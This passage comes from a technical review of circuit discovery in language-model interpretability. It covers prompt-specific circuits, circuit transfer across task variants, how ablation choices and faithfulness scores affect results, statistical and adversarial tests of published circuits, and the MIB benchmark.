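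The author recommends reporting the variance of an effect alongside its mean. In the evenly mixed example, the standard deviations are 0 for P, 1 for Q and 2 for R, so reporting them would show the difference. But a high variance doesn't show what caused it. The author also warns against removing prompts until the variance looks small, because this resembles p-hacking, the practice of trying analyses until one gives the desired result.

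### Circuits for single prompts

Researchers can avoid averaging over prompts by finding a separate circuit for each prompt and comparing the results. Wu and colleagues did this in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M for subject–verb agreement, IOI and Greater-Than. For each task, they took 1,000 prompts in different templates and scored every edge on each prompt using their conductance method, CEAP. They generally made the circuits large enough that faithfulness was, on average, within 0.2 of the ideal value of 1.

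For agreement in GPT-2 small, the circuits formed two groups, with many shared edges within each group and almost none between them. Selecting edges by a cutoff can exaggerate small differences, so Wu and colleagues also compared the rankings of all the model's edges under each prompt. A two-dimensional map of these rankings showed the same two clusters, so the cutoff alone doesn't explain the split. They report that circuits depended on the template in both models and all three tasks. The IOI evidence for GPT-2 small is weaker, because even circuits of 6,000 edges, nearly a fifth of the model's total, missed the faithfulness target.

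The agreement templates share a label, but they differ enough that a linguist could reasonably call them separate problems. In a frame like "The [noun] from the [nouns]", the model has to match the verb to the first noun and ignore the second. In "The [nouns] said the [noun]", the last word determines the answer. Another frame is just "The [noun]".

Wu and colleagues also tested a circuit from one subject-verb agreement prompt on another. The first prompt was "The senators like to watch television shows and", and the second was "The teachers the parent". Their circuits had 712 and 754 edges, with about 164 in common. On the second prompt, the full model gave the right verb forms 0.120 more probability than the wrong ones. The prompt's own circuit gave them 0.072 more, but the circuit from the senators prompt gave them 0.224 less. Wu and colleagues say that a patch meant to encourage plural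 verbs encouraged singular ones. The second prompt as printed calls for a singular verb, which would reverse the two forms in their description, but either way the senators circuit favored the wrong form.

This shows that the circuit didn't transfer, but not that it pushed the model toward the wrong verb form. Everything outside the circuit carried values from a corrupted prompt that calls for the opposite form, so the wrong form would probably have scored higher even if the circuit had contributed nothing. Telling these cases apart would require the corrupted prompt's own score, which Wu and colleagues don't report. Transfer partly worked in the other direction. The circuit from the teachers prompt scored 0.257 on the senators prompt, compared with 0.353 for the full model.

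### Families of IOI circuits

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, reached a similar conclusion with a method that needs no corrupted prompts. Their method, ACC++, traces why each attention head attends where it does. A head's raw attention score from token d to token s is

score(d, s) = x(d)ᵀ Ω x(s) = Σₖ σₖ [x(d) · uₖ] [vₖ · x(s)]

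Here x(d) and x(s) are the residual stream vectors at the two tokens, and Ω combines the head's query and key weights. The singular value decomposition splits Ω into pairs of directions uₖ and vₖ with strengths σₖ. Whatever an earlier component writes along one of these directions is a candidate signal. ACC++ removes the candidates in order of their effect on the head's attention until the attention falls below a threshold. The removed signals become edges of the circuit, and the procedure then moves back to the heads that produced them.

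Franco and colleagues built 3,000 IOI prompts from 15 wordings, filling each one 100 times in each name order. They traced a circuit for every prompt that the model answered correctly and grouped the circuits by Jaccard overlap. In GPT-2 small, the circuits split cleanly by name order into an ABBA family and a BABA family, and the wording made no clear difference. In Pythia-160M, they grouped mainly by wording. In Gemma-2 2B, they tended somewhat to separate by name order, but several clusters mixed name orders and wordings. In mGPT, a multilingual model, the circuits for English, Spanish, French and Portuguese prompts grouped first by name order and then by language.

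The circuits for the two prompt families in GPT-2 small share many parts. Both use head 9 in layer 9, one of the name movers from the original IOI circuit, but different signals direct it. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", the answer is the second name of the pair. Four earlier heads add a signal to "Kelly" that appears to mark the second item in a pair. Another head writes a matching signal at "to", which leads the name mover to attend to "Kelly". In ABBA prompts the answer is the first name, so the model can't use this mechanism, and the name mover instead receives more general signals about repeated or parallel structure.

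A language model wrote these descriptions from the text passages that best matched each signal, and Franco and colleagues call them suggestive rather than conclusive. For one of the "second item" signals, the best matches were mostly computer code and formulas in which "2" follows "1" or "y" follows "x". The signals also differ by a measure that doesn't rely on the descriptions. In typical circuits of the two families, the combined signals that reached the name mover at "to" had a negative cosine similarity.

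The families also became easier to separate as Franco and colleagues compared them in more detail. They were least distinct when the comparison covered only which heads and MLP blocks appeared, and most distinct when it covered the directions that carried the signals. Whether GPT-2 small has one IOI circuit or two therefore depends partly on how much detail a circuit should include.

Mixing the name orders can also make a component look indispensable when circuits for each order can work without it. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found a chain of three edges in GPT-2 that chose the right name 86.7% of the time with everything else set to zero. When they banned these edges and searched on the mixed dataset, they found no circuit with an accuracy above 80%. Searching on ABBA and BABA prompts separately, they found working circuits without the three edges, each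 using less than 3.5% of the model's edges.

### Changing only the names

Chen and colleagues also tested a smaller change by running EAP on IOI prompts that differed only in the names, for example with Alice and Bob in place of John and Mary. EAP always gives the same result on the same prompts, so any difference between the circuits had to come from the names. The circuits did differ, and they overlapped less as the researchers kept more edges.

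Changing the order of the names changes the structure of the prompt, but replacing John and Mary with Alice and Bob leaves the task the same under any sensible definition of IOI. Some variation in the scores is still expected because names differ in other ways, such as how often they occur in training text. The falling overlap suggests that the strongest edges are the most consistent and that differences accumulate among weaker ones, as they would if many edges had similar scores near the cutoff. Since EAP is also a rough estimate of the true patching effects, this result is better evidence about EAP than about how GPT-2 handles names.

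### Testing a circuit on other versions of its task

Low overlap doesn't establish that a circuit fails on other wordings. Rai and colleagues tested this directly by finding a circuit on one version of a task and measuring its faithfulness on another. They used four tasks:

- IOI
- addition
- sequence completion, in which the model continues a repeated sequence
- entity binding, in which the model reads a list such as "the key is in box D, the rose is in box C" and then names the contents of one box

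They wrote 32 variants of these tasks, changing the syntax, the complexity or the kind of words. For example, they replaced active sentences with passive ones, two people with three, and names with letters. Each variant had 600 prompts for the search and 200 for testing. The models were GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For a circuit C(i) found on variant i, the loss from using it on variant j is

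Δ(i → j) = f(C(j), j) − f(C(i), j)

where f is faithfulness on the test prompts of variant j. Rai and colleagues counted the transfer as a failure if the loss was larger than the noise they estimated by resampling the test prompts. Each count in the table is a pair of variants in one model.

| Task | Transfer in both directions | In one direction | In neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
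| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Fewer than a third of the pairs transferred in both directions, but 101 of the 136 pairs come from entity binding, so the totals mostly reflect that task. Sequence completion always transferred, while IOI transferred in both directions in only 3 of 21 cases. Transfer in only one direction is ambiguous, because one circuit may contain what the other needs. In Llama, for example, a circuit for adding three numbers also worked for adding two, but not the reverse.

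In entity binding, faithfulness fell most when the question asked about a different item. In Qwen, a circuit found on questions about the first item had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Circuit overlap fell gradually with distance, from 0.60–0.76 for neighbouring positions to 0.41 for the first and eighth. There is therefore no obvious point where one mechanism ends and another begins, unlike the sharp split in Wu and colleagues' agreement prompts.

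Edge overlap also poorly predicted whether a circuit would transfer. The median overlap was 0.45 for pairs that failed in both directions, 0.55 for pairs that transferred in one direction, and 0.54 for pairs that transferred in both.

### Grouping prompts before the search

The usual faithfulness test can miss this variety. Rai and colleagues showed this by mixing addition and entity binding prompts in equal numbers and searching for a single circuit in Llama, keeping the top 5% of edges each time.

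| Prompts used for the search | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit did at least as well on each task as the circuit made for that task. It was mostly a combination of the two single-task circuits. Of its edges, 28% appeared in both, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity binding circuit and 2% in neither. A researcher who believed that the dataset contained one task would not have discovered the mistake from the faithfulness scores.

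Rai and colleagues propose Data-driven Circuit Discovery, which sorts the prompts into groups and then runs an ordinary search on each group. Their version of the sorting step has four parts:

1. Score every edge on each prompt separately.
2. For each prompt, mark the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99% of the total score.
3. Compress these long lists of marked edges to 20 numbers per prompt.
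4. Group prompts with similar numbers using k-means, a standard clustering algorithm.

The researchers treat the groups as hypotheses and test them by checking which prompts ended up together and whether each group's circuit is faithful only to certain kinds of prompt. As a control, they split the same prompts at random and repeat the search.

The method separated different tasks well. In GPT-2 small, it divided a mixture of IOI and sequence-completion prompts into seven groups, each containing only one task. Each group's circuit generally worked on its own task and failed on the other, whereas circuits from random groups worked on both.

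Results within a single task were less clear. For the seven pairs of variants that had failed to transfer in either direction, the sorting largely kept the two variants apart. In four of these pairs, different circuits were also clearly faithful to different variants, and a fifth pair showed a weaker division. Random splits produced some division in two of the seven. For the other pairs, the method didn't consistently reveal more structure than random splitting did. Rai and colleagues also told the algorithm how many groups to form in these tests, because it otherwise divided the prompts too finely, and a researcher who doesn't already know the variants wouldn't have that number.

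### A milder effect from paraphrasing

These findings contrast with those of Méloux and colleagues, whose circuits changed fairly little when they paraphrased the prompts. On IOI, the overlap was 0.89 in GPT-2 small, 0.88 in Llama-3.2-1B and 0.74 in its instruction-tuned version. On Greater-Than, it was 0.64 in the base Llama model and 0.85 in the tuned one. These changes are milder than Wu and colleagues suggest when they cite the work as evidence that paraphrasing can produce dramatically different circuits.

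The set-ups differ in several ways. Méloux and colleagues compared circuits averaged over whole datasets, while Wu and colleagues and Franco and colleagues compared circuits for single prompts. An average can stay almost the same even when individual prompts use different edges, as long as the mix of prompts stays similar. Méloux and colleagues also searched with EAP-IG and generally found much smaller circuits. They did not paraphrase the agreement prompts, which they considered too simple, so their results can't be compared with the sharpest split that Wu and colleagues found. No experiment in these papers varies these differences one at a time, so the cause of the disagreement is unknown.

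Both results can be true, because paraphrasing a dataset's prompts may leave its average circuit mostly unchanged even though that circuit poorly describes how the model processes some individual prompts.

### Several algorithms or too broad a task

Wu and colleagues mostly blame the models when circuits differ between templates. They argue that a person can solve all the prompts in a task with one algorithm, so a single circuit should be able to do so too. In their view, a model that uses a different circuit for each template is storing redundant algorithms, which is a failure of compression and therefore a sign of limited intelligence. They also argue that nobody can list every possible template, so a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, and an intervention based on known templates may fail on new ones.

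The evidence doesn't fully support that last argument. An unlimited number of templates doesn't imply an unlimited number of circuits, and the 15 agreement frames produced only two groups. If new templates usually fell into known groups, researchers could describe a task with a short list of circuits. The warning about interventions still holds, because a researcher can't tell in advance whether a new template will fall into a known group.

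Alternatively, researchers may have defined the tasks too broadly. Rai and colleagues want a circuit's scope to depend on which prompts share a mechanism rather than on a label chosen beforehand. Wu and colleagues similarly propose defining a task as the set of prompts that engage the same circuit. This explanation fits the agreement templates, some of which pose different grammatical problems. It fits IOI less well because the prompts divide by name order in GPT-2 small and by wording in Pythia-160M, so no single redefinition of the task would fit both models.

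Defining tasks by their circuits also makes it impossible to test whether a circuit generalises within its task. If prompts belong to the same task only when their circuits match, any prompt on which a circuit fails belongs to another task by definition. The boundaries between tasks would be only as reliable as the method used to find the circuits. EAP, for example, would put prompts about Alice and Bob in a different task from prompts about John and Mary.

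There is good evidence that GPT-2 small handles the two name orders differently, since Franco and colleagues and Chen and colleagues found signs of it with unrelated methods. But "two algorithms" may overstate the difference, because the ABBA and BABA circuits share many heads and signals, and circuits with different edges can still perform the same computation. In other tasks, how well a circuit works on new prompts varies. Sequence completion circuits worked on every variant that Rai and colleagues tried, while entity binding circuits worked less well the further the question moved from the position where they were found. A researcher who wants to describe a whole task with one circuit therefore has to test it on each kind of prompt separately.

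## How replacement values and faithfulness scores shape the result

When researchers remove a component from a running model, they have to replace its output with another value, because later components still need an input. They choose this value when they score edges and again when they test the finished circuit. The choice can change both the circuit and its score, even if the model and the prompts stay the same.

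### Four kinds of replacement

In zero ablation, researchers replace a component's output with zeros. This removes everything the component contributes, including any part that is the same on every prompt. Mean ablation substitutes the component's average output over a set of prompts, which keeps what is constant across the set and removes what varies. In resample ablation, the new value comes from a run on another prompt, either random or matched, with matched prompts used in the activation patching for IOI. In noise ablation, researchers add random numbers to the input vectors for some of the tokens, run the model, and use the resulting values as replacements.

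Each replacement tests for something different. Suppose that on IOI prompts one attention head contributes only the information that a name comes next, while another contributes which name it should be. Zeroing either head damages the answer. Mean ablation over IOI prompts damages the answer only when applied to the second head, because a name comes next in every prompt, so the first head's information survives the averaging. When researchers add noise to the input, they test which components pass on its effects, and the result depends on how strong the noise is.

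A replacement value can also disrupt the model by adding misleading information. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call this spoofing and distinguish it from deletion, the loss of the information the component carried about the prompt. Spoofing may cause the model to treat the prompt as a different one. The new value may also contradict what other components pass on, which puts later layers in a state that never occurred in training.

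Replacing a component's output with zeros or strong noise may give the rest of the model values that the component never produces in normal use. An average can also be a vector that no single prompt produces. Resampling uses values that the component produces on other prompts, but these can still be inconsistent with the other activations in the run. Taking the values from matched prompts reduces this inconsistency because those prompts share most of their words with the original.

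### Corrupting or restoring, nodes or edges

Researchers can test whether a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour by running the clean prompt and corrupting everything outside the circuit, or by running the corrupted prompt and restoring the circuit's components to their clean values. Miller and colleagues point out that the two tests are not equivalent. In the first, information from the clean prompt can reach the output only through the circuit. In the second, clean information also flows from the circuit's components along edges that the circuit leaves out, so the test may attribute to the circuit effects that depend on other parts of the model.

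The choice between replacing nodes and replacing edges has a similar effect. Replacing a node's output changes what every later component receives from it, while replacing an edge changes the input to only one of them. When researchers test a circuit by ablating the nodes outside it, all the connections between the remaining nodes stay intact, including those that the circuit excludes. Wang and colleagues described the IOI circuit as a set of edges but tested it by ablating nodes.

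### Re-scoring published circuits

The researchers Fred Zhang and Neel Nanda had already compared some of these choices and recommended best practices for activation patching. In 2024 Miller and colleagues studied a larger set. They broke a circuit test down into six decisions:

- how finely to divide the model
- whether to ablate nodes, edges or whole paths
- what replacement value to use
- whether to ablate at every token position or only at some
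- whether to corrupt or restore
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything else

They compared seven earlier studies, and no two had made the same six decisions.

They then re-scored the IOI circuit by its logit difference as a percentage of the full model's. The original 87% came from mean ablation of nodes at specific token positions. Switching from nodes to edges raised the score substantially. With edges and specific positions, the combination closest to what Wang and colleagues had proposed, the median was well over 100%. Ablating at every position lowered the score. So did resampling instead of averaging, though the difference was statistically significant only for nodes. Some combinations gave scores below zero, meaning the circuit gave the wrong name a higher logit than the right one.

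Smaller details also affected the score. Wang and colleagues had computed their averages from about seven prompts per template, and the score kept rising as Miller and colleagues averaged over more prompts. It was also higher for BABA than for ABBA prompts.

Two other circuits were similarly sensitive to replacement values. The docstring circuit, from a small four-layer model, predicts the next parameter name in the documentation of a Python function. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges, the circuit did much better with averages than with resampled values. The Sports Players circuit, from Pythia-2.8B, recalls which of three sports an athlete plays. Replacing the whole model's activations with averages gave about 33% accuracy, which is chance. Replacing them with values from a prompt about an athlete in another sport gave 0%, because the replacement supplied a wrong answer. The circuit's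 accuracy also fell to 0% under resampling. Miller and colleagues note that this doesn't refute the original work, which aimed to find where the model looks up the fact rather than isolate a complete circuit.

Nobody knows which score is right for a trained model, so Miller and colleagues used Tracr, which compiles a short program into a tiny transformer whose algorithm is known. One such model computes, at each position, what share of the tokens so far are "x". One of its edges carries only the position of each token. Position is the same in the clean and corrupted prompts, so resampling this edge changes nothing, and the resampling circuit leaves it out. Zeroing the edge destroys the position information, so the zero-ablation circuit includes it. Conmy and colleagues had taken the zero-ablation circuit as the correct answer but searched for it with resampling, and their methods seemed to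 fail. When Miller and colleagues took the resampling circuit as the correct answer instead, all three search methods they tested recovered it perfectly.

They conclude that "the task cannot be separated from the ablation methodology." A researcher who wants the IOI circuit to include the mechanism that decides to output a name should use zero ablation, and one who takes that decision as given should use mean ablation. This explains the Tracr result well, since the two circuits are correct answers to different questions, but it doesn't explain every difference they found. Someone who averages over seven prompts instead of a hundred is asking the same question and estimating the average less precisely.

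### Changing the strength of the disturbance

Méloux and colleagues varied the strength of a single type of replacement. They corrupted prompts for GPT-2 small by adding random noise to the token vectors at nine amplitudes from 0.01 to 5, then compared the circuits they found. The coefficient of variation of the overlap between circuits peaked at an amplitude near 0.2, where some pairs of circuits overlapped much more than others. They infer that small and large disturbances highlight different components, and they advise researchers to report results over a range of strengths. The 0.2 figure can't be used as a general threshold because the scale of token vectors differs between models. The peak also doesn't mean that average overlap was lowest at that amplitude.

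They compared EAP-IG searches on the instruction-tuned Llama-3.2-1B that differed only in their replacement values. On Greater-Than, averages gave a circuit of 28 edges and matched prompts gave one of 16, all of which were in the larger circuit (an overlap of 0.57). Position-specific averages gave 33 edges, only 14 of them among the 28 found with ordinary averages, and the circuit's error rose from 0.19 to 0.41. On subject–verb agreement, switching between averages and matched prompts changed a single edge.

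### Choosing the replacement on principle

Li and Janson propose a way to settle the choice. They ask how well the model could have done without a component, and answer with optimal ablation, which replaces the component's output with the constant that does the least damage:

a* = argminₐ E[L(M(x; a), M(x))]

M(x) is the full model's output on prompt x, M(x; a) is its output when the component has the constant value a, and L measures how much the two outputs differ. E averages over the task's prompts. No formula gives a*, so Li and Janson start from the component's mean output and improve it by gradient descent.

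They prove that no replacement that ignores the current prompt can do less damage than a*, the best constant. Zeros and averages are constants. Random resampling draws a constant at random, so its expected damage is an average over constants and can't be lower than that of the best one. All these methods delete everything the component carried about the current prompt, so any damage beyond that of a* must come from spoofing.

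By this measure, spoofing accounts for most of the damage that older methods detect. For the median component of GPT-2 small on IOI, optimal ablation did 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 18% as much as random resampling and 33% as much as mean ablation. It did 89% as much damage as replacement with values from matched prompts. The proof doesn't cover matched prompts, because a value from a matched prompt still depends on the current prompt and may carry useful information.

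Li and Janson also searched for whole circuits. On IOI with 1,000 edges, the best circuits under optimal ablation had 32% less divergence from the full model than the best under matched prompts, and 62% less than the best under mean ablation. They take a comparison with the hand-made IOI circuit as further support for optimal ablation. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size was only 29% closer to the model than the hand-made one. Under the other methods, circuits smaller than the hand-made one were still 84 to 85% closer. If the hand-made circuit does contain the important parts, the other methods score it too low.

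That argument holds only if the hand-made circuit is good, which later tests give reason to doubt. The lower divergence is also partly a result of the method, which fits the constants to minimise the same quantity used as the score. The result of optimal ablation still depends on the prompts, because the best constant is fitted to one dataset and can supply anything that all its prompts have in common, such as the fact that a name comes next. Li and Janson acknowledge that some spoofing can remain, because every possible value may give the model some information.

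### Faithfulness on a single prompt

Even after researchers settle on a replacement, they have to turn the circuit's output into a score. The faithfulness formula of Hanna and colleagues amounts to q / Q, where Q is the full model's change in score between the corrupted and the clean prompt, and q is the change when only the circuit can respond. Wu and colleagues work with the distance from the ideal value of 1, which they call unfaithfulness:

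unfaithfulness = |1 − q/Q| = |Q − q| / |Q|

The division causes trouble when Q is small. In this invented example, the circuit misses the model's effect by the same amount on both prompts.

| | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| Full model's effect, Q | 4.0 | 0.1 |
| Circuit's effect, q | 3.6 | 0.5 |
| Gap | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Faithfulness | 0.90 | 5.00 |
| Unfaithfulness | 0.10 | 4.00 |

The average of the two faithfulness scores is 2.95, far from the perfect score of 1. Averaging the effects before dividing gives 2.05 / 2.05, or exactly 1, even though the circuit was wrong on both prompts. Miller and colleagues found the same kind of discrepancy in the IOI circuit. Wang and colleagues had averaged first, and averaging the percentages instead gave substantially higher scores. Scores on individual prompts were as extreme as tens of thousands of percent, and even the middle half of the scores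 spanned up to 50 percentage points.

Wu and colleagues argue that this variation is "largely benign". The scores still varied widely when they searched for a separate circuit for each prompt, which ruled out the explanation that a circuit built from average scores suits some prompts better than others. On one subject–verb agreement prompt in GPT-2 small, unfaithfulness was 0.267 with 31 edges and rose to around 80 with more edges. The very high scores usually came from prompts on which the full model's effect was close to zero, but the absolute gap between circuit and model tended to be larger where the model's effect was larger.

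They also explain why small effects are associated with poor scores. On prompts where the model responds strongly, a few edges account for most of the total score. On prompts where it responds weakly, those edges' scores shrink the most and the total is spread more evenly, so a circuit of fixed size captures a smaller share. The pattern held for the templates of all three tasks they examined, in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M.

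The small denominator is a good reason not to read a score of 80 as a catastrophic failure. If Q were 0.001, for instance, the circuit would have missed by only 0.08 in probability. But the small denominator doesn't explain the rise from 0.267 to 80. Q is the same for every circuit tested on that prompt, so the gap must have grown about 300-fold as the circuit gained edges. Wu and colleagues treat such jumps as a weakness of scoring on a single input, and they smooth them by taking the worst score at that size or any larger one. Their account of weak responses also partly supports the critics, because a circuit that captures a smaller share of the computation on some prompts is a less complete explanation of those prompts.

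The reply doesn't explain the other disagreements over scoring. Zero and mean ablation can give different results on the same prompts, even with the same denominator. Near-zero effects also probably don't cause the wide middle range of scores on indirect object identification (IOI), because GPT-2 small usually scores the correct name clearly higher than the wrong one.

### Statistical tests of published circuits

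A faithfulness of 0.87 is hard to judge without something to compare it with. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, replaced the single score with statistical tests of what an ideal circuit should do. Three of the tests are strict:

- **Equivalence:** the circuit should outscore the full model on about half of the prompts, as it would if the differences were due to chance.
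- **Independence:** once researchers knock out the circuit, the scores of what remains should be statistically unrelated to the full model's scores.
- **Minimality:** removing any edge of the circuit should matter more than removing an edge from a random path added to it.

The tests covered two compiled Tracr circuits and four circuits from trained models. One of the four is the induction circuit, which continues a repeated sequence by copying what followed it earlier.

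| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Tracr circuits | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction | fail | pass | pass |
| Docstring | fail | fail | unclear |
| IOI | fail | fail | fail |
| Greater-Than | fail | fail | fail |

Shi and colleagues could remove about half of the edges in the Greater-Than circuit, and about a fifth of those in the IOI circuit, without reducing faithfulness. The paper contradicts itself on the docstring circuit, which passes the minimality test in the main results but fails it in the appendix.

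The equivalence test is very demanding because it counts how often a circuit outscores the model and ignores by how much. A circuit that scored 1% below the model on every prompt would fail as badly as a useless one. The IOI circuit outscored the model on 24% of prompts, and the other three circuits did so on 10% or fewer. In the equivalence and independence tests, passing is weaker evidence than failing, because a circuit passes if the data don't reveal a problem. Shi and colleagues didn't study how often the tests miss one.

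The circuits did far better when compared with random circuits. The IOI and Greater-Than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. Shi and colleagues conclude that the published circuits fall short of the ideal but are far from random.

The replacement value affected these tests too. On IOI and Greater-Than, knocking out the entire model with values from matched prompts did less damage than knocking out the circuit alone. If damage measured how much of the mechanism was gone, knocking out the entire model would do at least as much. The anomaly disappeared with zero ablation. Shi and colleagues conclude that knockout damage can't establish a circuit's quality by itself.

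### Worst-case prompts

A circuit can also match the model on average but fail badly on particular inputs. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) looked for such failures by pairing each of 1,000 clean prompts with each of 1,000 corrupted ones. For each of the million pairs, it measured the KL divergence between the model's output and the circuit's. It repeated the test with the matched pairs that the circuits' discoverers had used, where both prompts in an IOI pair have the same place and object.

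| Circuit | Mean, matched pairs | Worst, matched pairs | Mean, free pairs | Worst, free pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.59 | 8.83 | 5.15 | 14.64 |
| Docstring | 1.38 | 9.97 | 3.91 | 12.07 |
| Greater-Than | 0.08 | 0.60 | 2.09 | 5.31 |

The IOI failures involved ordinary sentences. After "Then, Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to", the model's first choice was "Tiffany" and the circuit's was "them". The circuit did especially badly on prompts about a kiss or a necklace, so the researchers suspect that parts of the model outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. The Greater-Than circuit did much better. In its ten worst free pairs, its first choice always matched the model's.

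Free pairing raised the average divergence about ninefold for IOI and 26-fold for Greater-Than. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso defend it by arguing that the published explanation of IOI doesn't use the place or the object, so changing them shouldn't matter. But free pairing also creates the conflicts that Li and Janson call spoofing. Seven of the ten worst docstring pairs used the same corrupted prompt, which had a parameter named "file", and the circuit often output "file" although the clean prompt had no such parameter. The circuit may be missing a part, as the researchers believe, or the replacement may only have been misleading.

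The matched pairs are therefore the fairer test, and the IOI circuit still fails some of them, for example by repeating the giver's name with high confidence. Such failures are rare, and only 1% of the matched IOI pairs had a divergence above 2.49. The paper also calculates that a researcher needs 1,049 independent pairs for the sample's 99.5th percentile to be an upper bound on the true 99th percentile with 95% probability.

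### A common standard for scoring

Researchers could not easily tell whether a new search method was better than an old one because there were so many ways to score a circuit. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that fixes most of these choices. Its circuit track covers IOI, arithmetic and two kinds of multiple-choice question, in four models from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B. Every prompt has predetermined counterfactual partners, and the final scores come from a private test set.

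Faithfulness in MIB is the usual ratio, with the fully ablated model as the zero point. Because it depends on circuit size, Mueller and colleagues measure it at ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the edges, and combine the results into two scores:

CPR = ∫₀¹ f(k) dk

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(k)| dk

Here f(k) is the faithfulness of the circuit that contains a share k of the edges. A method scores well on CPR (circuit performance ratio), where higher is better, if it finds the parts that help the model do the task. To score well on CMD (circuit–model distance), where lower is better, it must find circuits that behave like the model, including where some parts work against the right answer.

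EAP-IG did best on average. On IOI in GPT-2 small, its CMD was 0.03, compared with 0.75 for random circuits. Searches that used counterfactual values generally beat those that used averages or optimal constants. On the same task, plain EAP had a CMD of 0.03 with counterfactual values, 0.29 with averages and 0.30 with optimal constants. Mueller and colleagues expected this, because the benchmark also tests circuits with counterfactual values. They included one model trained to contain a known IOI circuit, so they could check directly how well each method separated the right edges from the wrong ones. On that model, counterfactual values did slightly worse, scoring 0.73 compared with 0.78 for averages and 0.77 for optimal constants, where 1 is perfect. The large advantage of counterfactual values on CMD may therefore come mostly from searching and testing with the same replacement.

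Researchers have adopted the standard. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a competition based on it, and *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025) presents an entry that reached the best CPR and CMD on the leaderboard by combining several search methods. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses CMD to compare scoring methods on Llama 3.1. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) objects that CMD can penalize correct scores. If a method correctly gives a high score to a component that works against the answer, that component enters the circuit early, which lowers the circuit's faithfulness and worsens the CMD.

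To make methods comparable, MIB fixes one question for all of them. Mueller and colleagues accept that the counterfactual prompt largely defines the task and that no measure of success is perfect. The two scores also give little weight to the small circuits that researchers usually publish. Suppose a method's circuits recover nothing until they contain more than 2% of the edges, then improve steadily and match the model from 5% onwards. The failure up to 2% adds 0.02 to the CMD, and the remaining gap between 2% and 5% adds 0.015, for a total of 0.035. A method can score almost as well as EAP-IG did on IOI even if every circuit it finds with at most 2% of the edges is useless.

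## How search settings change the circuit and the claim drawn from it

After choosing prompts, replacement values and a score, researchers still have to choose a search method and its settings. They decide how to estimate each edge's effect, how to combine the estimates across prompts, where to set the cutoff and in what order to test the parts. Many of these settings are defaults in a software library, and some have no counterpart in the model.

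### The order in which ACDC tests heads

Because ACDC removes edges permanently as it goes, its result can depend on the order of testing. The heads within a layer run in parallel, so their testing order is arbitrary. By default, ACDC tests them in index order. Chen and colleagues searched for IOI circuits in GPT-2 small several times, shuffling that order and keeping everything else the same, including the threshold. The circuits had 353 edges on average and chose the right name about 91% of the time. Only 174 edges appeared in every circuit, while 608 appeared in at least one.

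The order in which ACDC tests components can change the circuit when some components are redundant. Suppose two heads, X and Y, carry the same information and the model needs only one of them. Removing either one changes the output by less than the threshold, but removing both changes it by much more. If ACDC tests X first, it removes X and then keeps Y, because removing Y as well would exceed the threshold. If it tests Y first, it keeps X. The two circuits work equally well, but neither shows that the model has a spare head.

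The 174 edges found in every run are 29% of the 608 found in at least one. This understates the overlap between two typical circuits, because each added run can remove edges from the first count or add them to the second, so the percentage can only fall. About half of an average circuit didn't depend on the order. The order mattered much more with zero ablation, where the circuits averaged 2,195 edges, with 302 in all of them and 6,951 in at least one.

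Chen and colleagues also varied the search objective. They used Edge Pruning, which gives every edge an adjustable switch and learns by gradient descent which switches to turn off. The method involves chance, so repeated runs give different circuits. When the objective was to match the model's full output distribution on IOI, the lowest overlap between any two circuits was 0.34. When the objective was only to get the right name, the lowest overlap was 0.06, although the circuits were slightly more accurate (98.7% compared with 97.0%). Chen and colleagues suggest that matching the full distribution retains edges that preserve the model's general output and have little to do with the task. Circuits can therefore be repeatable because the objective covers more than the behaviour under study.

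### Estimators and averages

Méloux and colleagues kept the data fixed and compared several relatives of EAP. One version of EAP-IG blends the clean and corrupted prompts at the model's input, and another blends the values inside the model. A simpler variant averages the gradient at only the clean and corrupted ends. Researchers also have to combine an edge's scores across prompts. A sum ranks edges by their mean effect, while a median gives a low score to an edge that matters a lot on fewer than half the prompts.

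The table shows the circuits for Greater-Than in the instruction-tuned Llama-3.2-1B. Overlap is measured against the 28-edge circuit in the top row, which Méloux and colleagues use as the median of the set. The number of shared edges follows from the sizes and overlaps.

| Estimator | Scores combined by | Replacement values | Edges | Shared edges | Overlap | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, inputs | sum | averages | 28 | 28 | 1.00 | 0.19 |
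| EAP-IG, inputs | sum | matched prompts | 16 | 16 | 0.57 | 0.20 |
| Two ends only | sum | matched prompts | 16 | 13 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| EAP | sum | matched prompts | 23 | 15 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| EAP-IG, internal values | sum | matched prompts | 17 | 4 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| EAP-IG, inputs | median | matched prompts | 10 | 3 | 0.09 | 0.20 |

The fifth and sixth circuits each differ from the first in two settings, so their low overlaps with it can't be attributed to either setting alone. But the second circuit lies inside the first, so it can share at most four edges with the fifth and three with the sixth. Changing only the estimator therefore gives an overlap of at most 0.14, and changing only the sum to a median gives at most 0.13.

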